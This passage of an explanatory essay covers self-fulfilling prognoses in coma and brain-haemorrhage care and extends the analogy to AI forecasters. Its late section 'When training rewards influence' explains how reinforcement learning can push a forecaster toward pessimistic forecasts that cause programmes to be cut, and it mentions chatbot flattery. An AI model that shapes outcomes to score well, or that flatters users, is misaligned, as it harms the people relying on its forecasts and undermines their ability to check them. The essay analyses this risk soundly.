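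The sepsis alarm is a different kind of case because an ordinary accuracy test exposed its weakness within three years of its release. The idea that using a prediction model is an intervention, and needs testing as one, was already old by then. Van Amsterdam and colleagues trace it to at least the 1990s.

### A known problem that researchers left in place

Some of the ignorance was avoidable. In 2012, *Serial measurement of neuron specific enolase improves prognostication in cardiac arrest patients* tested whether changes in the blood level of enolase, the protein from damaged nerve cells, could predict how comatose patients would do. The researchers acknowledged that all studies of this kind are susceptible to self-fulfilling prophecies, yet they let the treating doctors see the enolase levels. They pointed out that their hospital never withdrew treatment because of a blood marker alone,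 but its doctors considered the blood results in every decision. A high level could therefore have tipped a decision toward withdrawing treatment, and the patient's death would then have counted as a correct prediction.

In *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors…*, Khaliq, Pomar Forero and colleagues (2026) reviewed 221 papers, published through 2022, on the tests that guidelines recommend after cardiac arrest. About half (109) mentioned the problem of self-fulfilling prognosis, and 43 also described some attempt to reduce it.

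Many papers also left out information readers need to judge the problem. Of the 139 that reported deaths, 61 reported when the patients died and 43 reported how. Only 27 reported how often doctors withdrew life support, and another seven reported that culture or the study's protocol ruled out withdrawal. Only one study kept the test it was investigating out of the assessments doctors used to decide whether to withdraw life support.

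This is a conference abstract without journal peer review, and it counts only what researchers reported, so some teams may have taken precautions they did not mention. It still helps to separate two kinds of failure. Researchers who would not keep a patient on a ventilator just to check a forecast had a good ethical reason. Leaving out how many patients died after withdrawal, and when, is much harder to excuse, because collecting this information would have taken little effort and harmed nobody.

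### How hidden mistakes spread to new tests

Developing a better test may not solve the problem. Mertens and colleagues argue that the old test's hidden mistakes can corrupt the evaluation of the new one, even if the treating doctors never see the new results.

Suppose that 40 of 100 comatose patients would recover with continued treatment. An established test predicts a poor outcome for 34 of the patients, including four who would have recovered. The doctors withdraw life support from all 34, so the hospital records 36 recoveries and 64 poor outcomes. Researchers also try two new tests on the same patients and keep the results secret. Each new test correctly predicts a poor outcome for 40 of the 60 patients who could not have recovered. Test A also wrongly predicts a poor outcome for the same four patients as the old test, while test B makes no such errors.

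| | Test A (repeats the old errors) | Test B (avoids them) |
|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate | 4/40 = 10% | 0/40 = 0% |
| Measured false positive rate | 0/36 = 0% | 0/36 = 0% |
| True sensitivity | 40/60 = 67% | 40/60 = 67% |
| Measured sensitivity | 44/64 = 69% | 40/64 = 63% |

Test B is better but looks worse, because its correct predictions that the four patients could recover appear in the records as four failures to predict a death. Researchers who compared the tests on these figures would choose the one that repeats the old mistakes.

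Mertens and her colleagues recommend adjusting for the old test's estimated false positive rate. If that rate is r, and doctors withdraw life support from everyone the test marks, then:

hidden recoveries = recorded recoveries × r / (1 − r)

With r at 10%, the formula gives 36 × 0.1/0.9 = 4, which is correct. But it doesn't identify the four patients, so the researchers wouldn't know whether a new test had marked them. They would learn only that each new test's false positive rate is between 0% and 10%.

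The old test's error rate is also uncertain. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.7% for a missing N20 response, the brain's reaction to an electrical pulse at the wrist. Goetze and colleagues found no such errors among 20 patients who recovered well, but a group that size would show none about one time in five even if the true rate were 7.7%.

Mertens and her colleagues describe two other ways the mistakes can spread. In one, doctors act on the new test's results, so the test helps to produce the outcomes that confirm it. In the other, engineers refine the test once it is in use, with records of patients who died because of its forecasts.

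### Keeping results from the treating staff

Blinding the treating staff, which means not showing them the results of the test under study, addresses the first of those two routes. It is standard practice in many other kinds of trial but rare here. Mertens and her colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies (12%) reported it. In Khaliq and colleagues' larger review, 25 of 221 studies (11%) did. The two reviews probably overlap, but there is no sign in them that blinding became more common.

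Blinding only the people who interpret a test is easier than blinding the treating doctors, but it does less to solve the problem. In the German study, the neurologists who classified the EEGs did not know how the patients were doing, so a patient's death could not bias them toward a gloomier reading. But the tests were part of routine care, so Goetze and her colleagues could not withhold the results from the treating doctors or the families.

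A trial of temperature control uses another partial version, described in its protocol, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*. The doctor making the forecast does not know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. This keeps the doctor's opinion of the treatment from influencing the forecast, but the doctor still needs to see the test results to make one.

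Staff have good reasons to see some results. An EEG can reveal seizures that need treatment, and sometimes the experimental test is the best information a doctor has. Mertens and her colleagues advise that if a doctor asks for a hidden result, researchers should remove that patient from the data or at least report the request. But doctors are likely to ask about the patients they find hardest to judge, so leaving them out could make the test look more reliable than it is.

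Blood tests allow a neater solution. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* is the protocol for EARLY-NEURO, a study that measures neurofilament light, another protein from damaged nerve cells. Staff freeze the blood samples, and the laboratory analyses them after the trial has ended, so the results cannot influence decisions to withdraw treatment.

The treating doctors can still see the study's EEGs and brain scans, so a self-fulfilling prophecy is possible, as the protocol acknowledges. The frozen samples could also have the same problem as tests A and B. If doctors withdraw life support because of a misleading EEG, a reassuring neurofilament level will appear to have been wrong. Neither review measured how much a test's apparent accuracy falls when doctors can't see its results, so the case for blinding rests mainly on reasoning.

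### Waiting

Waiting helps partly because many patients wake or die in the first few days, which makes a forecast unnecessary. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (2023) gives this as the reason for its recommended delay. Of the patients who wake and were not cooled, 64–88% wake within 72 hours of their heart restarting. Of all patients, 10–15% become brain dead, and a similar share die of heart or lung failure in the first few days despite life support.

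By the same figures, 12–36% of the patients who eventually wake take longer than 72 hours. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* (2026) reports that 9.4% of patients who were still comatose at 72 hours later woke, and cites a French study that found 12%. The researchers suspect that many of these patients had only moderate brain injuries, and that this was hidden by midazolam, a sedative that builds up during long infusions, especially when the patient is cold. If so, it would make more sense to count the wait from when the sedative has cleared than from when the heart restarted.

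The evidence that waiting saves lives comes mostly from studies of brain haemorrhage. Morgenstern's patients, who had five days of full treatment, died much less often than the ICH Score predicted, but his study had no comparison group. At Salford, early orders and deaths both fell after the hospital introduced its care bundle, but the bundle did not require doctors to wait.

Doctors often limit care early, even where guidelines tell them to wait. The Catalan hospitals limited care for a fifth of haemorrhage patients on the first day. Early decisions are also common after cardiac arrest. In *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest*, Lagebrant analysed 1,829 patients from a large international trial. Doctors assessed 881 of them under the trial's protocol, typically after 110 hours. They withdrew life support from 36% of patients in both the assessed and unassessed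 groups, but half of the withdrawals came within 141 hours for assessed patients and within 53 hours for the others.

The protocol may not have caused this delay. A patient whose doctors withdrew life support after 53 hours could not have been assessed after 110 hours, so the groups would have differed even if the protocol had no effect. Doctors also made some of the early withdrawals for reasons other than expected brain damage. The figures do show that a formal assessment on day four or five comes too late to protect many patients.

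EARLY-NEURO may lead to earlier forecasts. It tests whether two unfavourable results at 24 hours can identify patients with a poor outcome without error. Its researchers argue that a 72-hour delay may not always be necessary, because doctors now use less sedation and have better tests. The surrounding trial randomly assigns patients to deep or minimal sedation, which should show whether sedation makes the tests less reliable. It also strongly discourages doctors from withdrawing life support before 72 hours because they expect brain damage. The last follow-ups are due at the end of 2026.

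### Requiring two signs to agree

Of the fixes for coma prognosis, the two-sign rule has the best evidence of accuracy, because none of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more unfavourable findings recovered well. We know much less about whether the rule changes what doctors do. In Mannheim, doctors withdrew treatment from more than a third of the patients whose results did not meet an even stricter standard.

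One obstacle may be that doctors who have to wait for a distant laboratory decide without the enolase blood test. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026) found that doctors followed the guidelines more closely after a hospital began processing the test locally. The study was small, comparing 39 patients before the change with 30 after it, and other changes at the hospital could explain the difference.

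The study also can't show whether the change saved anyone. The researchers included only patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment after an assessment, and 68 of the 69 died in hospital. If better testing had persuaded a doctor to continue treatment and the patient had recovered, that patient would not have been in the study.

### Correcting the data after withdrawal

Researchers who build a prediction model have to decide how to handle patients whose treatment stopped. They could count these patients as never waking, leave them out, or censor them, which means counting what happened to a patient up to a certain time and treating everything afterwards as unknown.

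Take 100 comatose patients with the same recorded signs. Ten wake in the first three days. Doctors then withdraw life support from 60 of the others, and 6 of the remaining 30 wake later.

| Treatment of the 60 patients in the data | Calculation | Estimated chance of waking |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as never waking | 16/100 | 16% |
| Leave them out | 16/40 | 40% |
| Censor them at withdrawal | 1 − (90/100 × 24/30) | 28% |

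In the third calculation, 90 of 100 patients fail to wake in the first period, and 24 of 30 fail to wake in the second. Multiplying the two rates gives a 72% chance of never waking. The second method would give too high an answer even if the doctors had chosen the 60 by drawing lots, because leaving them out ignores the fact that all 60 had already gone three days without waking.

Censoring gives the right answer if the 60 patients had the same chance of waking as the 30 whose treatment continued. Then 12 of the 60 would have woken, for a total of 28. If the doctors were correct that none of the 60 would ever wake, the right answer is 16%. Doctors usually withdraw treatment from patients who look worse, so the true figure may well lie between the two. A model can reduce the error by including the signs that guided the doctors, but only if someone recorded them.

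Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, compared two of these approaches on 1,254 patients from Pittsburgh and Birmingham, Alabama, 29% of whom woke. Both models used information from soon after arrival, including EEG measurements and scans. The first predicted the time to waking and censored patients when doctors withdrew life support because of expected brain damage. The second predicted whether a patient would wake and counted those patients as not waking. A third model estimated each patient's chance of withdrawal.

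The researchers put the first two models' predictions on a common scale and compared them for patients with different chances of having life support withdrawn. For patients with a higher chance, the model that counted withdrawals as failures systematically predicted worse outcomes than the other model. We would expect this if it had partly learned to predict the doctors' decisions.

The censoring model had an average AUC of 0.93 in Pittsburgh and 0.83 in Birmingham. These figures can't show which model was right about the withdrawn patients, since nobody knows whether they would have woken. The more pessimistic model could be more accurate for some of them, if the doctors noticed something missing from the data. The study therefore shows that the choice of method changes forecasts, but not that either method improves treatment or survival.

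*Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (Shen, Elmer and Chen, 2023) studied 922 patients with models that predict which of three events will happen first: the patient wakes, has life support withdrawn, or dies of another cause. The models update their predictions as more EEG data arrive. When a doctor asks for a forecast, the method gives the patient's chance of waking if treatment continues, because the doctor is trying to decide whether to withdraw it.

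This question is more useful, but the answer still depends on past patients whose treatment continued. If doctors kept treating those patients because they looked stronger, the answer may be too hopeful for a patient who looks weaker. Separating the three events made the model at least as accurate as simpler versions, though again only on observable outcomes.

#### Asking experts instead

In their review of 1,431 Pittsburgh deaths, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in the missing outcomes with experts' opinions because they were dissatisfied with the alternatives. They explain that counting every patient whose treatment was withdrawn as a poor outcome assumes that doctors never make mistakes. Leaving those patients out produces a model that doctors can't properly apply to a new patient, because they don't yet know whether they will withdraw treatment.

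The experts often disagreed. In 46% of cases, their estimates for the same patient differed by at least two steps on the seven-step scale, and in 19% by at least three. A gap of three steps could mean that one expert saw no chance of recovery and another put it at 5–10%. The typical expert was still very confident, even when the group disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%.

Expert review can therefore find cases that deserve a closer look, but it would be a poor source of "correct" outcomes for training a model, because engineers who used the experts' median estimate would replace one set of doctors' beliefs with another. The experts also saw the cases only after the patients had died, so the review could not change their treatment.

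### A separate forecast for each treatment

An ordinary forecast mixes together the treatments that past patients received. For a group of similar patients:

ordinary forecast = share treated × chance with treatment + share untreated × chance without it

The cancer centre described earlier had already been refusing radiotherapy to 80% of patients with fast-growing tumours. The survival forecast for patients with these tumours was 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%, which was wrong for anyone who knew which treatment they would get. A conditional forecast gives a separate figure for each possible treatment, here 50% survival with radiotherapy and 25% without.

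The choice of forecast can reverse the decision. A doctor who reserved radiotherapy for patients with the best ordinary forecast would give it to the slow group, whose chance of survival was 60% with or without it, while a doctor who compared the conditional forecasts would give it to the fast group.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models, which statisticians call prediction-under-intervention models. They warn that the models need either large, high-quality randomised trials with detailed pre-treatment records, or ordinary records that capture every important reason for choosing a treatment. Hospitals seldom have either for the withdrawal of life support. The data from Korea, Italy and Germany are valuable because they include patients whose treatment continued despite poor test results, and without such patients a conditional forecast is mostly guesswork.

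Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because each patient receives only one of the treatments and the prediction for the other can't be compared with an outcome. A model that predicts outcomes well under the old treatment policy may still be wrong about what would happen under a new one.

### Randomising access to a model

An impact trial avoids this difficulty by comparing groups of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best design gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. The researchers then compare the average outcomes of all patients in each group, including those for whom the model predicted nothing unusual.

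Randomising individual patients, as in the Cleveland sepsis trial, is statistically efficient, but the same doctor may then treat patients in both groups. If she learns from the alarm that a certain combination of signs often comes before sepsis, she may also treat patients without the alarm sooner when they show those signs. The trial would then underestimate the alarm's benefit. Randomising clinicians reduces this problem, and randomising whole wards reduces it further, because colleagues on a ward often share patients and advice.

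The price is a larger trial. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information. Statisticians adjust for this with:

effective number of patients = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of patients per ward, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 250 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the divisor is about 3.5, so a trial of 10,000 patients would provide as much information as one that randomised about 2,900 patients individually.

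For example, suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 8.5%. They need about 11,700 patients if they randomise individually, but about 40,800 if they randomise 163 wards of 250 patients each. This helps explain why the Saudi trial needed tens of thousands of patients, and why few hospitals could run such a trial alone.

A staggered start like the one in the Saudi trial appeals to hospitals that want every ward to get the new tool. But patients on wards with the alarm tend to arrive later in the trial, when other care may have improved, so the researchers have to adjust for the date.

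None of the trials described so far tested a forecast that doctors use to decide whether to withdraw life support. Researchers could run such a trial by giving the ICH Score to doctors on some wards and withholding it on others. This may be easier to justify than it sounds, because doctors and families on all the wards could still stop treatment, and nobody would have to keep a patient alive for research against the family's wishes. The researchers would need to measure disability as well as survival, and follow patients for at least several months, because many haemorrhage patients improve late.

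If doctors in the trial were just as pessimistic without the score as with it, both groups would have the same death rate, even if doctors in both were giving up on patients who could recover. The trial would correctly show that the score made no difference, but it would not detect the harm from pessimism in general. To measure that harm, researchers could instead randomise the treatment policy, for example by asking some wards to continue full treatment for a longer minimum period when the prognosis is indeterminate.

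### What regulators ask for

Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that regulators focus on predictive performance. Their objection concerns the US Food and Drug Administration's principles on good machine learning practice (2021) and on planned changes to a model (2023), and a reflection paper from the European Medicines Agency (2023). They acknowledge that the American documents call for monitoring to keep patients safe, but say the European paper recommends monitoring only predictive performance.

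They published this reading in April 2025, and it does not establish what either agency requires now. They also say that guidelines on validating prediction models focus on discrimination and calibration, and they cite the 2015 version of TRIPOD, a checklist for papers about such models. TRIPOD+AI replaced that version in 2024. It is also a guideline for reporting research, so a hospital could fail to monitor what happened to its patients even if the developer followed it fully.

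Monitoring outcomes would be an improvement, but it is weaker than a trial. A hospital could record death rates and treatment decisions for selected groups of patients before and after it adopts a model. At the cancer centre, this would have shown that patients with fast-growing tumours were no longer getting radiotherapy and were dying more often. But in a real hospital, a new drug or a change in the mix of patients could cause a similar change in death rates, or hide one caused by the model.

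### Ranking the remedies

The table puts first the remedies with the best evidence that patients lived who would otherwise have died.

| Remedy | Effect on forecasts | Effect on treatment | Effect on survival | How widely used or followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising use of the model | Reveals whether acting on them helps | Faster or more intensive care in some trials of alarms | Fewer deaths in the Saudi and Taiwanese trials | Uncommon; no trial described here tested a forecast used for withdrawal |
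| Waiting | Makes many unnecessary | Delays decisions when doctors comply | Probably better after haemorrhage, but without randomised evidence | Often ignored |
| Requiring agreeing signs | No false predictions among 413 patients | Uncertain | Not shown | Followed only in part |
| Studying patients whose treatment continued | Exposed errors in single tests and supported the two-sign rule | Indirect, through guidelines | Not shown | Possible in few places |
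| Correcting the training data | Less pessimistic for patients likely to have treatment withdrawn | Not shown | Not shown | Tested on past records |
| Expert review | Produces estimates that often conflict | None, since the patients had died | None | One large review |
| Keeping results from treating staff | Should make accuracy estimates more honest; size unknown | Not shown | Not shown | About one study in nine |

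Randomised trials come first in the table because they measured deaths directly, but all of the trials that found fewer deaths tested alarms that called for more care. For someone who wanted to know which coma forecasts to trust, studies of patients whose treatment continued would come first, because they provide most of the support for the two-sign rule. For a patient in a coma today, the remedies with the most support are waiting and looking for a second sign, but doctors often do neither.

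## Where AI forecasters resemble the clinical cases and where they differ

The ICH Score estimates the risk of one outcome in one kind of patient, whereas a general-purpose AI forecaster can estimate the probability of almost any event that someone can describe precisely, such as a war, a rise in the oil price or the success of a research programme. Most of these systems consist of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, plus software that makes them search the news, break a question into parts and combine several estimates.

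### How accurate the forecasts are

ForecastBench is a public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. In July 2026 its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. The best came from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically level with the superforecasters.

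The test has two kinds of questions. "Dataset" questions are about figures such as share prices or counts of violent incidents. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about one-off events. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system has since beaten the median superforecaster forecast on market questions too.

ForecastBench starts from the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench then adjusts the score for the difficulty of each question and converts it to a scale on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

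The adjustment matters because the humans and the AI systems answered different questions. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute concedes that the comparison gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, rejects the claim of parity for this reason in *Not So Fast*. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that many questions depend more on access to data than on judgement, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually do well by luck. The human result on market questions also rests on only 57 resolved questions, according to *The copier line*, and these together count as much as the superforecasters' 521 dataset questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

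In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where 0 means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the humans did better, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still individually finished above every bot. Then in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

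Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few months away. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks humans still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this. AI systems are also unproven at conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

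### Who uses them

Investors are the best-documented users. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, whose research lab wants to create an "artificial investor" (Bridgewater, *AIA Labs*). In *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News), a founder of the forecasting company Preseen says that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. A founder of Mantic says that some customers use its forecasts when they trade, and that this probably already has a small effect. Mantic also gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector, and has worked for the British government. These are the sellers' own accounts, and they don't identify a decision that a forecast changed.

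Governments and international bodies openly use forecasts of armed conflict, but mostly from specialised models trained on past violence. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use one called CAST, and that the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted another, VIEWS. The magazine also asked the think-tank RAND to run its new AI forecasting system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, which gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. It is unclear how much of that system is AI, because *Integrated strategic forecasting*, a summary of the paper behind the method, describes it as a mixture of scenario planning and crowd forecasts.

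Other accounts describe how governments might use AI forecasts. Van de Laar's *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?* suggests that forecasts could help officials choose between policies. The Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* describes a possible future in which British analysts help ministers interpret AI predictions of policy outcomes.

None of these accounts describes a general-purpose AI forecast that changed its own outcome. Such cases may exist but go unreported, since hedge funds and ministries have good reasons to keep quiet about the forecasts they act on. An official at the UN Development Programme told The Economist that predictions of unrest will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance. But researchers have measured the harm only in patients, not any comparable harm from general-purpose AI forecasts, so the comparison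 has to rely on reasoning.

### A programme that loses its funding

Suppose a foundation asks an AI whether a research programme will reach its goal. With continued funding, the real chance is 60%, but the AI wrongly says 10%. The foundation cuts the funding, and the chance falls to 2%. The AI's expected Brier score is:

0.02 × (0.10 − 1)² + 0.98 × (0.10 − 0)² ≈ 0.026

If the AI had correctly said 60% and the foundation had continued, the expected score would have been:

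0.60 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.40 × (0.60 − 0)² = 0.24

| AI's forecast | Foundation's response | Real chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Continues funding | 60% | 0.24 |
| 10% | Continues anyway | 60% | 0.49 |
| 10% | Cuts funding | 2% | 0.026 |
| 2% | Cuts funding | 2% | 0.020 |

The wrong forecast gets a score about nine times better than the correct one. Over 100 such programmes, it would also lead to 58 fewer successes. The mistake would be obvious only if the foundation ignored the advice.

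Adjusting for difficulty can make this worse, because it gives the AI the most credit when traders don't know about its influence. *The copier line* reports that ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast is due. Suppose traders don't know about the AI's advice and price the programme's success at 60%. After the cut, their expected squared error is 0.356, so the AI appears to have beaten the market by a wide margin on a hard question. If they had known the cut was coming, they would have priced success at about 2%, and the AI would have looked slightly worse than the market.

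A forecast can depend on funding without making this obvious. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed, so he asked FutureSearch's AI how likely American infections were to halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These forecasts may well be right. But one reason in FutureSearch's explanation was the project's budget of under $500 million, which it described as "likely far too little". A donor who took the 7% as a judgment of the science, and so gave nothing, would help keep the project underfunded and make success less likely.

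### Missing outcomes and small numbers

A cancelled programme leaves the same gap in the record as Hans's death, because nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. Whether the cancellation counts in the AI's favour depends on the question it was asked. If the question was "Will the programme reach its goal by 2030?", the answer is no, and an AI that predicted failure gets a good score. If the question was "Will it reach its goal if it keeps its funding?", there is no answer to score, and a prediction market would refund the bets. Unlike a patient's death, a cancellation can also be reversed, since another foundation may revive the programme.

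Researchers could study haemorrhage and cardiac arrest because hospitals had thousands of similar patients. Many political forecasts have no comparable group of cases. The 20% forecast for Iran concerns one country in one year and is compatible with either outcome. Grants and business loans are closer to the clinical cases because a foundation or bank handles many of them.

If the error is as large as in the example, even a few exceptions would be informative. Suppose the foundation continues to fund three programmes that the AI gave a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least two succeed is about 3% if the AI is right, and about 65% if each programme's real chance is 60%. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that programmes forecast at 10% really succeed 15% of the time, the foundation would need about 300 exceptions.

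In medicine, the exceptions came from hospitals and countries that kept treating patients. Some users of AI forecasters already persist despite poor forecasts. Alexander asked the same two systems about a cryptographically verified treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, and they estimated its chances at 1% and 2.2%. His movement had recently put its money and energy into such a treaty, and he didn't give up, because he thought the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved themselves. If enough campaigners persist despite such forecasts, their results will show whether the forecasts are too low. But campaigners probably persist most when they know something encouraging, much as families continue treatment for patients who show some hopeful sign. Their successes would therefore overstate the chances of the causes that others abandoned.

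### The same advice for everyone

Hospitals could be compared because their doctors had different habits. If every foundation consults the same AI, that variety could disappear. Suppose ten foundations consider a good programme, and each has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they all follow one AI that has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance is 70%, and none of them would then fund the programme and find out that the AI was wrong.

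Consulting several AI systems may not help much. The two that Alexander tried gave similar answers to both of his questions. We would expect this if both were accurate, but also if they relied on similar language models and the same news.

Some medical predictors are also widely shared. Many hospitals use the ICH Score, and hundreds installed Epic's sepsis model, but doctors in different places still responded differently. An AI forecaster could reach many more kinds of decisions because its forecasts are so cheap. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Fybish and Susnjak describe performative power, a measure of how much a firm can affect people's behaviour. A company that supplied forecasts to most foundations, banks and ministries would have a lot of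 this power, even if each customer used the forecasts responsibly.

### How readily people defer

In the survey of neurologists and neurosurgeons, a favourable score made doctors less likely to recommend limits on treatment. For AI forecasts, the evidence is mostly opinion and anecdote. People may also resist a forecast that threatens something they care about.

Alexander expects people to accept precise forecasts more readily from machines than from humans. He argues that people may dismiss a human who gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, because they think nobody could know that so exactly, but that an AI giving the same number matches what they have seen in science fiction. This is a guess, and his own response to the treaty forecast is a counterexample. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, suggests that working out how to use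 accurate forecasts may be the harder problem.

People sometimes act on AI output before checking it. According to a CNN investigation described in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the American military planned to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air, according to two of CNN's sources, when staff discovered that the report was AI-generated and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They could check the claim before anyone boarded the ship because it was about the present, but a foundation that doubts a forecast about the future of a programme it funds can find out whether the forecast is right only by continuing the programme.

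### How long the answer takes

The Erlangen haemorrhage patients whose doctors limited care on the first day died after a median stay of one day, whereas Alexander's question about respiratory infections won't have an answer until 2040. A long delay gives people time to notice a mistake and restore the funding. But users then have to judge the AI by its record on questions that resolve much sooner, and its developers will probably have replaced it many times before anyone knows whether it was right.

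Delay would also make the outcome weaker evidence of whether the forecast was accurate when made. If ten foundations cut a field's funding in 2027 and researchers move to other work, restoring the money in 2035 may not bring them back. The programme's chance of success could then be close to the AI's original forecast, even though that chance was far higher when the AI made the forecast.

### When training rewards influence

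The points in the ICH Score are fixed, so the deaths that followed a high score did not change the scoring. But an AI forecaster's developers may keep training it on new results. If they reward it for accuracy about events that its own forecasts affected, the training can favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

Suppose the foundation cuts any programme with a forecast below 30%. The developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system produces varied answers and training makes the ones with better scores more common. Over many similar programmes, the AI sometimes forecasts 60% and sometimes 10%. The 60% forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.24 and the 10% forecasts average 0.026, so training makes the low forecasts more common. Further training would move them towards 2%, where the average score is 0.020. None of this requires the AI to want the programmes to close, or to represent the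 fact that anyone reads its forecasts.

Reinforcement learning can do more than the retraining at the cancer centre, which moved the forecasts towards whatever had happened. If developers retrained an AI that correctly forecast 60%, it would keep making that forecast, because the foundation would continue to fund the programmes and 60% of them would succeed. Reinforcement learning can push the AI away from that forecast towards another correct forecast whose outcome is easier to predict. Retraining a model and minimising its error differed in the same way in the biased coin example.

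The pressure arises only if someone acts on the forecasts and the AI is rewarded according to the outcomes of those same forecasts. The AI must also give sufficiently different answers during training. If its answers varied only between 55% and 65%, it would never produce a forecast low enough to trigger a cut, so training could not favour one. If the forecasts have only a slight effect, random variation in outcomes may prevent training from responding to it at all. Long delays also weaken the pressure, since developers can't reward a forecast about 2040 until the outcome is known.

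Some common forms of training avoid self-fulfilling forecasts. Hindustan Times describes how companies give an AI only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, and repeat the process with different instructions. The event is over, so the forecast cannot change it. Tournament questions are nearly as safe. Metaculus asked bots how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and their answers are unlikely to have changed how many Tesla built.

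*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor only on a fixed set of data and prior assumptions, and never rewarding it for the effects of using its forecasts. The data may still include outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. An AI trained on old hospital records could learn the doctors' pessimism, but the training would give it no additional reason to cause deaths that matched its forecasts.

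Selecting forecasters by their live records can bring the pressure back. Suppose a company trains ten forecasters on past events, gives each to a different foundation and keeps the one with the best live record. In the funding example, it would keep a forecaster that predicted 10% over one that correctly predicted 60%. Customers could have the same effect by moving to the supplier with the best record. Bengio and colleagues therefore also rule out letting deployment results influence the choice of later predictors.

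Medicine has a slower version of this selection. Researchers who compared tests A and B on recorded outcomes would have chosen the one that repeated the old test's mistakes. The ICH Score was not chosen this way, but researchers looking more widely for better scores could favor tests that matched doctors' decisions. AI developers can make similar comparisons automatically, thousands of times, and adjust the forecaster after each one.

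People can face the same incentive. Alexander mentions prediction market bettors threatening journalists into covering up information that would have lost them their bets, though he thinks such cases are fairly rare. The argument is still theoretical for AI forecasters. Bengio and colleagues note that training on human ratings already rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them, and they count chatbots' flattery of users as a current example of AI misalignment. That makes the mechanism plausible, but flattery doesn't show that a forecaster would learn to close programmes.

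### The case against the analogy

A doctor who stops a ventilator makes death nearly certain, while most people who use AI forecasts probably have little control over the event. A trader who pays for a forecast about the Strait of Hormuz can't reopen it. When nobody's response affects the outcome, the Brier score works as intended. AI forecasters therefore have a record of accuracy on outcomes they almost certainly didn't influence, which many coma tests lacked for decades.

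Many forecasts of bad outcomes lead people to do more, just as some hospital alarms lead to more care. A government that expects a flood may evacuate the area, and a company that expects new regulation may prepare for it.

These objections apply to most questions in today's tournaments. But they don't apply when the recipient of a forecast controls something needed for success and has reason to withhold it if the forecast is poor. FutureSearch's co-founder told Hürriyet Daily News that customers might use forecasts to decide which medical treatments would be best to fund. Alexander expects businesses to ask AI forecasters, before starting a new project, how much money it will make. A good record on elections and oil prices could make these customers more willing to trust the AI, even though their own decisions would prevent them from checking its forecasts.

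We also can't always predict whether the response to a forecast will make it more or less likely to come true. A forecast of unrest could lead one government to negotiate and another to arrest protesters, and the arrests could suppress the unrest or provoke it. An analogy with ventilator withdrawal would fit only the cases where the response helps bring about the predicted outcome.

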